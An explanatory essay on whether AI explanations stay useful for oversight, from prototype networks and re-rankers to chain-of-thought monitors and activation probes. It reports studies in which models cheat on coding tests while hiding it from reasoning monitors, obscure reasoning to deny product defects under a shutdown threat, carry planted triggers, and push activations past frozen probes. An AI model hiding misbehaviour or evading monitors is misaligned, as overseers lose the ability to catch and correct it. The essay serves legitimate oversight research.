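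The explanations look absurd. The strongest evidence that one bird was a least auklet was its eye's similarity to a car's headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4. The classifier identified lazuli buntings by comparing them with blue parts of cars.

The result is less strange given that the network never uses the stored picture, only the numbers that represent it. If a black wing and a black car door have nearly the same numbers, either can serve as the prototype with little effect on the scores. The final layer then learns which patterns of scores go with which species. In the same way, a navigator can work out a ship's position from its distances to several landmarks, whatever the landmarks are.

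The high accuracy with car parts shows that a prototype network can predict well without using the resemblance a person would see. Baniecki and Biecek warn that this is easy to miss when the pictures do look alike, because people tend to accept a match that confirms what they expect. The result doesn't show that the original bird prototypes were meaningless, though. The researchers deliberately replaced them, and anyone who saw the full photographs would notice the cars. A person can also sometimes guess what the network matched, such as the colour blue.

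They also showed that an attacker who controls training can plant a hidden trigger in a prototype network that changes the network's predictions while the displayed explanation hides the reason.

Baniecki and Biecek think concept bottlenecks would be harder to manipulate in these ways. People label the concepts in the training data, so nobody can replace "black wings" with a car door after training, as Baniecki and Biecek did with the prototypes. A user can also check each named concept against the image, and would easily notice if the model predicted black wings for a white bird. With a highlighted patch, the user has to guess what the network matched.

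They didn't test this, and at the time they knew of no studies of hidden triggers in concept bottlenecks. Parisini and colleagues cite later work that found leakage can make attacks with such triggers easier. A user can check whether a bird has black wings, but can't tell what else the model has encoded in the difference between a score of 0.8 and one of 0.9.

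## Does the explanation still reveal errors after it has been used to correct them?

An explanation helps people catch errors only if it tends to look wrong when the prediction is wrong. This is true even if the explanation determines the prediction and hides nothing. Using the explanation to correct the model could weaken that connection, because the correction may remove the errors that a person would have noticed.

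### Using the same evidence twice

In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 photographs of birds and gets 100 wrong. A user sees each label with the most similar stored photographs of that species. For 60 of the errors, the stored birds look clearly different from the new one, so a careful user would reject the label. For the other 40 errors and all 900 correct labels, the stored birds look similar to the new one. Of the 940 labels that pass this inspection, 40 are wrong, or 4.3%, compared with 10% of the original 1,000.

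An engineer then adds a re-ranker that compares the same photographs and corrects those 60 errors, raising accuracy from 90% to 96%. But the stored birds now look right for all 1,000 labels, including the 40 that are still wrong, so the viewer catches none of those errors. Looking at the photographs leaves the chance that a label is wrong at 4%.

The re-ranker is still useful. Forty errors get past the viewer with or without it, but it saves someone the work of finding the right species for the other 60 photographs. The danger is that an overseer who found that viewers caught 60% of the original classifier's errors may assume that they would do as well with the new system, and so expect only 16 of the 40 remaining errors to get through.

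### When the viewer and the re-ranker differ

The example assumes that the viewer and the re-ranker use the same evidence in the same way, so the re-ranker corrects exactly the errors the viewer would have caught. Without that assumption, the viewer could still catch 60 of the 100 errors and the re-ranker could still correct 60, but they might not be the same 60.

| Errors that both can deal with | Errors left after re-ranking | Remaining errors the viewer catches | Errors that get past both |
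|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 48 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 36 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

If the two failed independently, the expected overlap would be 36, and the viewer would catch 60% of the remaining errors, the same rate as before. With the smallest possible overlap, 20, the viewer would catch every error the re-ranker missed.

The loss also depends on how much the re-ranker corrects. Let h be the share of the original errors that the viewer would catch, r the share that the re-ranker corrects, and b the share that belongs to both groups. After re-ranking, the viewer catches

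(h − b) / (1 − r)

of the errors that remain. If the re-ranker corrects only 20 of the 100 errors, and the viewer would have caught all 20, the viewer's detection rate falls from 60% to 0.4/0.8, or 50%.

Real re-rankers also make some correct labels wrong, usually because a stored photograph of the wrong species looked like the better match. A viewer who judges similarity in the same way would accept those new errors too. But a system that multiplies two scores may keep a poorly matched label if the classifier was confident enough, and a viewer could still notice the mismatch.

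### How separate the bird comparator is from its classifier

The comparator in PCNN, the bird system, learned from the same photographs as the classifier it corrects. It also started from the classifier's image features, although training then adjusted them.

The comparator also depends on the classifier's list of ten candidates. The right species was missing from that list for 1.4% of the test photographs, and the full system mislabelled 11.4%, so the comparator could not have corrected about 12% of the remaining errors. In those cases, a viewer might notice that none of the stored photographs match.

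The classifier influenced the comparator's training pairs. This may have made the two networks' errors less alike, because the comparator was trained on the distinctions that the classifier made least reliably. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to boosting, which trains each new model with extra emphasis on cases that earlier models got wrong.

The comparator also improved classifiers it had never been paired with, which is further evidence of some separation. One of these was a vision transformer, which has a different design from the original classifier. Adding the comparator raised the transformer's accuracy from 82.40% to 88.45%, very close to the 88.42% the comparator achieved with its own classifier in the same test. So the comparator doesn't depend on the peculiarities of the classifier it came from. But the comparator reached 87.66% when it ranked the transformer's ten candidates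 by itself, so here too, much of the gain may come from adding a more accurate model.

Those gains don't show what the remaining errors look like to a person, but two smaller findings suggest that many look convincing. When the comparator wrongly accepted the original classifier's first choice, its average score was 91.85%, compared with 99.08% when it was right to accept. Nguyen and colleagues also examined pairs of different species that the comparator had wrongly matched, such as a black tern and a least tern, and found that the birds often looked very similar. They give only a few examples, but this is what one would expect if people and the comparator compared the photographs in much the same way.

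### Whether people catch the errors that remain

Nguyen and colleagues tested PCNN's explanations on 60 people without special knowledge of birds. For each of 30 test photographs, participants saw the system's label and five stored photographs, then accepted or rejected the label. One group saw five stored photographs of the predicted species, while the other saw one photograph of each of the five most probable species. The test photographs came from a pool of 600, half of which the system had labelled wrongly.

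| | Five photographs of the predicted species | One photograph of each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| All judgements correct | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Seeing several species more than doubled the share of errors that people caught, but it also made them reject more correct labels. Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the system is wrong. In normal use, about 114 of every 1,000 labels would be wrong, not 500. If people behaved the same way, those who saw one species would reject 25 wrong labels and 80 correct ones, while those who saw several would reject 56 wrong labels and 179 correct ones. The ranking of the two displays would then reverse, with 83% of judgements correct for one species and 76% for several. Accepting every label would be correct 89% of the time. Showing several species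 leads to more correct judgements only if the system is wrong more than about 29% of the time. Even below that rate, an overseer may think that catching each extra error is worth three extra false alarms.

These results also show that the stored photographs still had some value. At the system's normal error rate, 11.4% of labels are wrong before anyone checks them. Among the labels people accepted, 9.9% would be wrong for those who saw one species and 7.6% for those who saw several. Some of this reduction may come from the system's confidence in its label, which the example screens also showed.

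#### The comparison that is missing

Nguyen and colleagues asked people to judge only the re-ranked system's labels, not the original classifier's, so nobody knows whether people would have caught more errors before the comparator used the same kind of evidence.

The formula above gives a rough limit on the effect. The comparator reduced the number of errors by about 19.5%, and people who saw several species caught 49.31% of those left. Their original detection rate would have been 59% if they would have caught every error that the comparator corrected, and 40% if they would have caught none of them. So the rate could have fallen by about 10 percentage points or risen by about 9. These limits ignore the errors that the comparator introduced, which would allow a larger change in either direction.

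Researchers could test this directly by asking people to judge each of the original classifier's wrong labels alongside the stored photographs, then checking which of those errors the comparator corrects. If people mostly caught the errors that the comparator corrects, re-ranking would remove the errors that the photographs are best at exposing.

The errors left after re-ranking might also be harder to catch, for instance because the photographs being classified are blurred. To rule this out, the researchers could separately correct the original classifier with another ordinary classifier that removes just as many errors without using the stored photographs. People would then judge the remaining errors from both corrected systems with the same display. If they caught fewer after the comparator's corrections, the difference would be due to using the stored photographs both to correct predictions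 and to check them.

### Why wrong explanations convince people

People often accept wrong predictions even when nobody has used the explanation to correct the model. In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four kinds of visual explanation in 19 small studies with 950 participants. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. For bird images, they believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions and 62.8% of those from ProtoTree, which classifies an image through a sequence of prototype comparisons. They believed 67.2% of wrong predictions shown with a post-hoc heat map, so an explanation that played no part in the prediction was no better at exposing errors. Kim and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes.

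In another task, participants compared heat maps for four candidate species and chose the one they thought was correct. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right. When it was wrong, the heat maps gave them little or no help, and they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, which is about what they would have got by guessing.

Prototype networks are an extreme case of using evidence twice, because the matches a user sees have already contributed to the prediction. A wrongly predicted label usually has high similarity scores, so a user has to rate similarity differently from the network to catch the error. Participants did so (their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores), but they weren't clearly better than chance at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones. The user's ratings also have to be right where the network's scores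 are wrong, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know the birds.

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. To support this, they reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies and judged that the explanation allowed verification in five. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The other 24, including one with nearest neighbours, gave no clear evidence that explanations produced this benefit. The pattern is less conclusive than it looks because Fok and Weld sorted the comparisons themselves.

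Their theory does suggest when it is harmless to use evidence twice. If a system checks every path it draws through a maze and discards any that cross a wall, a person who traces the remaining paths will find no mistakes because there are none. Similarity between two birds is weaker evidence, because even after a system corrects every label that looks wrong, some plausible labels can still be wrong.

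Fok and Weld also imagined a maze with three exits, in which an AI predicts which exit has the shortest path. They expected that drawing only the path to that exit wouldn't help people much, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. The higher detection rate with several bird species fits this expectation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise cites experiments in which evidence for other answers made people less likely to rely on a wrong one.

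More recent explanations have not solved the problem. *EPIC* (2025) found that people who saw its prototype explanations usually recognised correct predictions but had trouble identifying wrong ones. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, found the same pattern more clearly. It prompted models to mark the important facts in a question and refer back to them in their written reasoning, which made the models more accurate on most of the 22 tasks. The researchers then showed 63 students answers produced this way, with or without the marked facts highlighted.

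Highlights helped the students recognise correct answers (84.48% against 78.82%) and work faster (47 seconds per answer against 62). But the students caught 54.83% of the wrong answers with highlights, against 72.21% without. Since both groups judged answers from the same prompting method, the difference came from showing the highlights. The study therefore shows that highlights that improve a model's answers can also make its mistakes more convincing, but it does not show whether the mistakes left after the improvement are harder to catch.

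### When another model does the checking

Developers increasingly use language models to check other models' work, so the viewer may also be a model, and it may judge evidence the same way as the system it is checking. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies.

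As a result, a model judging answers marks a wrong one as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

Newer models still share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each agreed with the reference answer 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have that correlation, they are both wrong in

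0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.048

of cases, or 4.8%, instead of the 0.64% one would expect if they failed independently. The second judge would therefore miss about 60% of the first judge's errors.

Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the reference answers, since good judges would all disagree with a wrong reference. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the references hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong far more often than judges that are wrong only 8% of the time, so a few bad references would affect their correlation less.

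Using models from different companies didn't help much. The average error correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models. Between leading models and much weaker ones whose weights are public, it was only 0.07. To express how much independent evidence a group of n judges provides, Hossain and colleagues use

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much as 1.4 independent judges. Six leading models provided as much as 1.9, and adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8. More independent evidence did not always mean better decisions, however. A majority vote of the mixed group of eleven was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%.

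Even a different type of checker may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models that grade work against set criteria. The two kinds of judge often made the same errors, so passing cases from one to the other improved results only a little.

These experiments mostly measure whether models make the same mistakes about answers, not whether one model can spot a faulty explanation from another. They still suggest that if a developer uses one language model to correct a system's reasoning and a similar one to monitor the result, the monitor may catch almost none of the errors that the corrector missed, which is close to the first row of the table. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers. To test a monitor this way, the developer would need cases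 that the corrected system still gets wrong.

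## What happens to the explanation when it is trained?

A test of an explanation applies to the model that produced it, and developers usually keep training their models. The fourth premise in the case for testing explanations was that training pushes an explanation towards whatever the training rewards. How much harm this does depends on whether the developer rewards the answer alone, the content of the explanation, or how well the explanation predicts the answer.

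### Rewarding only the answer

If a model gets a point for each correct answer, whatever it wrote beforehand, training favours reasoning that leads to correct answers. It does not reward the model for removing incriminating remarks or for keeping them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, point out that training shapes the text to help the model earn rewards, while a monitor uses it to predict something else, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor succeeds only if the text happens to contain the information it needs.

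Rewarding answers can even lead a model to give an answer that contradicts its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite an example Anthropic reported from training Claude Opus 4.6. The model repeatedly calculated that an answer was 24, noticed that it kept writing 48, and finally gave 48, the answer that training rewarded. Anthropic often observed this behaviour when the answer key was wrong, but rarely in ordinary pilot use. A reader would have noticed a problem, but a monitor that predicted the answer from the calculation would have wrongly predicted 24.

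Rewarding a model's answers can also change its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues in which training on outputs alone led models to obscure their reasoning, even on tasks they were not trained on.

Developers often want shorter reasoning too, because it costs less. Anwar and colleagues studied the effect by training the language model GPT-OSS-120B with a penalty on its longer responses, which applied only when all eight of its attempts at a question were correct. On difficult science questions, the median length of its reasoning fell by 70%, from 881 tokens to 261. Another model graded the reasoning for legibility and coverage, as in Emmons and colleagues' study, and the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The reasoning was still mostly complete, so this pressure seems fairly mild. The penalty also lowered the model's accuracy from 50.4%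 to 44.3%.

### Penalising what the model writes

A developer who finds a model planning to cheat might penalise it for writing such plans. The model can then avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it.

In an invented example, an honest attempt at a programming task succeeds 30% of the time and earns 0.3 points on average. Cheating always earns 1 point, but the developer subtracts 0.8 if the reasoning mentions it. Open cheating therefore earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, while silent cheating still earns 1. The penalty favours honesty only if the model can't cheat without writing out the plan, which is the condition in the argument from necessity.

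Baker and colleagues gave an early warning in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). According to Anwar and colleagues' summary, training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving in ways that are harder to recognise in the text.

Google later found the same pattern in a training run not designed to produce it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the company's account of how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of terms related to cheating fell by 61%, but features of its solutions associated with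 cheating became 26% more common, and the share of cheats it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who counted only the terms would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. If cheating actually rose by 26%, as those features did, there would have been 126 cheats at the end for every 100 at the start. Cheats the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. Reading the reasoning would still have exposed nearly two-thirds of the cheats, so the penalty made the reasoning less reliable as evidence but still useful.

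In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating at about the same rate throughout. This suggests the penalty caused the decline, but Google analysed existing runs and did not do a controlled experiment.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning by rewarding a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. They measured this by the mutual information between the reasoning e and the output y given the prompt x, I(y; e | x). They did not penalise particular content or reward a monitor's verdicts.

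To estimate it, they have the model write several chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt. They then calculate how likely each output would be after each chain of thought. With n attempts, the reward for attempt i is

[log p(y_i | x, e_i) − log((1/n) · Σ_k p(y_i | x, e_k))] / length of y_i.

The first term is high if the output was likely given its own chain of thought. The second term subtracts how likely the output would have seemed to someone who didn't know which of the n chains of thought the model had written.

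Suppose a model writes two chains of thought for a yes-or-no question. It would answer "yes" 90% of the time after the first and 10% of the time after the second, for an average of 50%. The reward for a "yes" after the first is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85. If the model would answer "yes" 90% of the time after either one, the reward is log₂(0.9/0.9), which is zero, because the choice of chain of thought made no difference.

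A model's chains of thought could be informative on average even if a few are very uninformative, and those few should worry an overseer most. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the rewards for each prompt at the 75th percentile, so the model gains nothing from making its most informative chains of thought even more informative. In their comparisons, this worked better than rewarding the average, for both typical and worst-case reasoning.

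#### Why a private code would be costly

Mutual information measures how well an explanation predicts the model's behavior, regardless of what the words mean, so training to increase it would also reward a private code like the full stop that meant "positive". For example, a model could write about sunshine before it cheats and about rain before it solves a task honestly.

To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far training may change what the model does after a given text. For a prompt x and reasoning e, the size of the change is

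Σ_y (p_new(y | x, e) − p_old(y | x, e))² / p_old(y | x, e),

where p_old comes from the model before this training. If the average change exceeds a set budget, training puts more weight on reducing it.

For example, suppose the starting model writes honest code 90% of the time after the sentence "I'll check the edge cases" and cheats the other 10%. To turn the sentence into a secret signal for cheating, training would have to reverse those percentages. That would be a change of 0.8²/0.9 + 0.8²/0.1, or 7.1, while the limit in the main coding experiment was 0.4. The model can instead write a different text that already led to cheating, which does not count toward this limit.

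A limit on the model's overall behaviour would not have the same effect. A model that cheats half the time could swap the meanings of two equally common sentences and still cheat half the time.

The limit preserves whatever effect a text had on the starting model, so it doesn't protect against a code that the model had already learned. It also doesn't ensure that people understand the text, so researchers have to test that separately.

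#### Repairing a model that hid its cheating

For the hardest test, Anwar and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to misbehave on short programming problems, rewarding it for passing a set of visible tests and for evading a monitor that read its reasoning. They selected a version that often cheated, meaning that its code passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. They then trained this version to write informative reasoning, with no reward for correct code and no feedback from a monitor. The table gives average percentages on new problems.

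| Model | Solutions that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheats the monitor caught | Other solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Informative reasoning, no limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Informative reasoning, with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

Without the limit, the model cheated least, but more than two-thirds of its solutions were wrong, and the monitor often flagged solutions that involved no cheating. With the limit, nearly half of the solutions were correct, and the monitor raised few false alarms.

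The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats, far too many for it to be the only safeguard. Undetected cheats fell from about 851 per 1,000 solutions before the repair to about 167 afterwards, mostly because there was less cheating. The drop in cheating alone would have reduced the number to about 262.

### Revealing a behaviour or replacing it

A reward for informative reasoning made the model cheat less, even though the reward does not depend on whether the model cheats. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can earn this reward. In revelation, the model keeps cheating but starts describing the cheat in its reasoning. In replacement, it changes both its reasoning and its behaviour, for example by working through the problem and writing correct code. Both make the output easier to predict from the reasoning.

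To find out which had happened, they let one model write the reasoning and another write the code:

| Reasoning from | Code from | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Model before repair | Model before repair | 12.0% |
| Model before repair | Repaired model | 10.8% |
| Repaired model | Model before repair | 47.6% |
| Repaired model | Repaired model | 48.2% |

The unrepaired model wrote correct code almost as often as the repaired one when it continued from the repaired model's reasoning. So it could already solve these problems, and the repair mainly replaced the reasoning it wrote. Swapping the reasoning roughly quadrupled the share of correct solutions, which is good evidence that the text affects the code.

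Anwar and colleagues suggest that replacement was easier because earlier training had punished open cheating, so the model rarely wrote reasoning of that kind. It could still reason honestly. A model that could cheat openly but couldn't solve the problems might have cheated openly instead. The effect on behaviour therefore depends on the starting model, and a developer can't assume that more informative reasoning will always improve behaviour.

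The monitor also caught a larger share of the remaining cheats, as one would expect from revelation. But the rate could have risen because the cheats that disappeared were the hardest to spot.

Another experiment, by Anwar and colleagues, gives some evidence against that explanation. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on invented documents that taught it to deny a company's product defects to customers. Other documents said that a monitor read the model's reasoning and that the model faced shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. The model learned to obscure its reasoning even though nobody rewarded or penalised that reasoning. In one case, it reasoned that because no public notice mentioned a confirmed defect, the right "public-facing" answer was that the defect wasn't known.

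Training for informative reasoning, with the limit, reduced explicit denials from 55.6% of answers about real defects to 24.5%, and the monitor's detection rate for denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Detection still rose from 38.6% to 92.6% when the researchers counted only scenarios in which the model had lied at least once both before and after training, so the improvement wasn't just due to a change in those scenarios. However, denials varied a great deal between runs, and before the invented documents the model had denied defects only 0.7% of the time.

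The repaired model's reasoning may be a good guide to that model, but it doesn't show why the earlier model cheated, so anyone investigating a past incident would need to examine the earlier model. A developer who trains a model to explain itself better also has to retest its behaviour, which the training may also have changed.

#### Models that nobody had made worse

Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models whose reasoning they had not deliberately damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, two monitors became better at predicting from the reasoning whether a response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe responses equal weight, rose by 3.3 to 10.8 percentage points. Unsafe responses became less common on two sets and stayed about as common on the third.

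One drawback is that the explanations get longer. On a set of ethical judgements, the average chain of thought grew from 33 sentences to 61. The share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the final answer rose from 15% to 18%, which could easily be chance. Such passages also made up a smaller part of the text, so a person would have more to read for each one. With the model that had learned to write briefly, the method recovered 56% of the lost quality on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but it recovered only 24% of the lost quality on mathematics problems.

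Reasoning can also predict an answer well and still leave out a cause, such as the patient's sex in Bürger and colleagues' thyroid experiments. Reasoning like that could earn a high reward for mutual information. Anwar and colleagues say they aim to preserve evidence of what a model will do and don't claim to give a complete account of its computation. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether, in stronger models, the gains survive later training or pressure to evade a monitor.

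### Training against the model's internal activations

A developer who no longer trusts the model's written reasoning can instead examine its internal activations with a probe, which is a small classifier. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum, z = w · h + b, where h is the list of activations at one layer, and flags the unwanted property if z is above zero. Developers fit the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers.

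People can use a probe's score to monitor a model, but they can also use it as a training signal. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". The worry is that a model will learn to evade the tools people use to inspect it, and that people will then have no way to notice. This is the same concern as with written reasoning, and two studies have tested whether it comes true.

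#### Toxic replies

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small language model that had no safety training. The model wrote five replies to each toxic online comment. They used a probe on the model's activations to pick the least and most toxic replies, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, they did the same with a classifier that read only the text of the replies.

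Afterwards, they tested probes that had played no part in the training and probes newly fitted to the trained model. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a toxic reply higher than a harmless one; guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Replies chosen by | Toxic replies after training | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
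| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The original model's replies were toxic 23% of the time, so all three methods helped. Surprisingly, the probes worked better after training that used them than after training that used only the text. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to prefer replies by their probe scores makes the model more likely to keep the features that the probe detects.

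That explanation is speculative. They ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the difference between 14% and 15% is a single reply. They also can't tell whether the model stopped producing toxic thoughts or only toxic text.

The advantage disappeared when Wehner and Fritz used a different method, which trained the model to imitate toxic comments while directly penalising high probe scores. The probe used in training had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same training without a penalty. Fresh probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores without changing their order much. If so, a monitor would miss more toxic replies until someone adjusted its threshold.

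#### Frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares training against a fixed probe with training against one that the researchers kept updating. They started with two models that readily complied with harmful requests. At each step, each model wrote responses, and training pushed its activations towards the region the probe classified as harmless. Another loss term discouraged changes in how the model answered ordinary requests.

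With a frozen probe, the model soon satisfied the training objective completely, but its responses still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. As critics of the technique had predicted, its activations had crossed the probe's boundary without a matching change in behaviour.

In the other version, the researchers refitted the probe after every change to the model, using the same labelled examples but the model's current activations. Harmfulness then fell substantially. In a separate experiment on honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B and tested whether it contradicted its stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one probe and to 0.75 with several.

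A probe indicates what to avoid, but not what a good response would be. The models trained on harmful requests explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. When asked how to make a bomb, one explained how to cook a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Many other responses were garbled. The honesty experiment did not have this problem, as the model challenged false premises or disclosed what it had previously concealed.

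#### Is a fresh probe an independent check?

After this training, the researchers fitted new linear probes. For harmfulness, these had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, they had an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 in the original models. The paper concludes that training against probes does not necessarily make later inspection impossible.

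A probe fitted after training is only partly independent of the probes used in training. It had no influence on the model, but in these experiments the new probes learned from the same labelled data as the old ones, and the main results come from further examples from the same source. If the labels don't capture a subtle kind of dishonesty, both the old and new probes will probably fail to detect it.

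The choice of examples may also explain why the property remained detectable. The researchers fitted the probes to activations from a fixed set of harmful and harmless texts, whereas training changed the activations behind the model's own responses. A model can learn to respond harmlessly and still represent the difference between the two kinds of text. So the high AUC shows that the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, but not that a fresh probe would catch the harmful responses the model still gives. To test that, researchers would have to collect those responses, label them without using a probe, and measure how many the fresh probe detects.

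Fitting and testing a new probe is easier for toxicity than for deception, because people can recognise a toxic reply by reading it. The main attraction of probes is that they might detect lies that nobody can identify from the text, but for such lies there may be no reliable labels to fit or test a probe with.

#### The dispute over using such tools in training

The company Goodfire has made this kind of training central to its plans. Its *Intentional design* proposes using interpretability tools, which are methods for understanding a model's internal workings, to shape what the model learns from each training example. Critics objected, and the researcher Neel Nanda defended work in this area in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He finds the objection odd because safety researchers at several organisations already do such work.

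Nanda doesn't know whether using these methods to train leading models would do more good than harm, but he thinks they could plausibly help a great deal and that it would be a mistake not to find out. He also sees little immediate danger, because companies would have to rebuild highly optimised training systems to use them. One commenter doubted this and asked why a company couldn't add the method in the later stages of training.

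Supporters also argue that although a sophisticated deceiver might fool a probe, a model would probably have to pass through a cruder stage first. Training could correct it then, before it learned to evade the probe. Critics can reply that a model may also learn evasion gradually, as training rewards each small success, and that the developer would lose the warning that a probe not used in training might have given.

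The frozen-probe results support the critics' point that a good score on a tool used in training is poor evidence that the model behaves well, but the refitted probes show that the training can still work. Wehner and Fritz cite other experiments in which training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on how it was done, so neither result is likely to hold in all cases.

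Keeping some tools out of training may not keep them accurate. In the toxicity study, the held-out probes did worst after training that used only the text of the replies and no probes. A developer who follows Mowshowitz's advice would therefore still have to retest the probes after each round of training.
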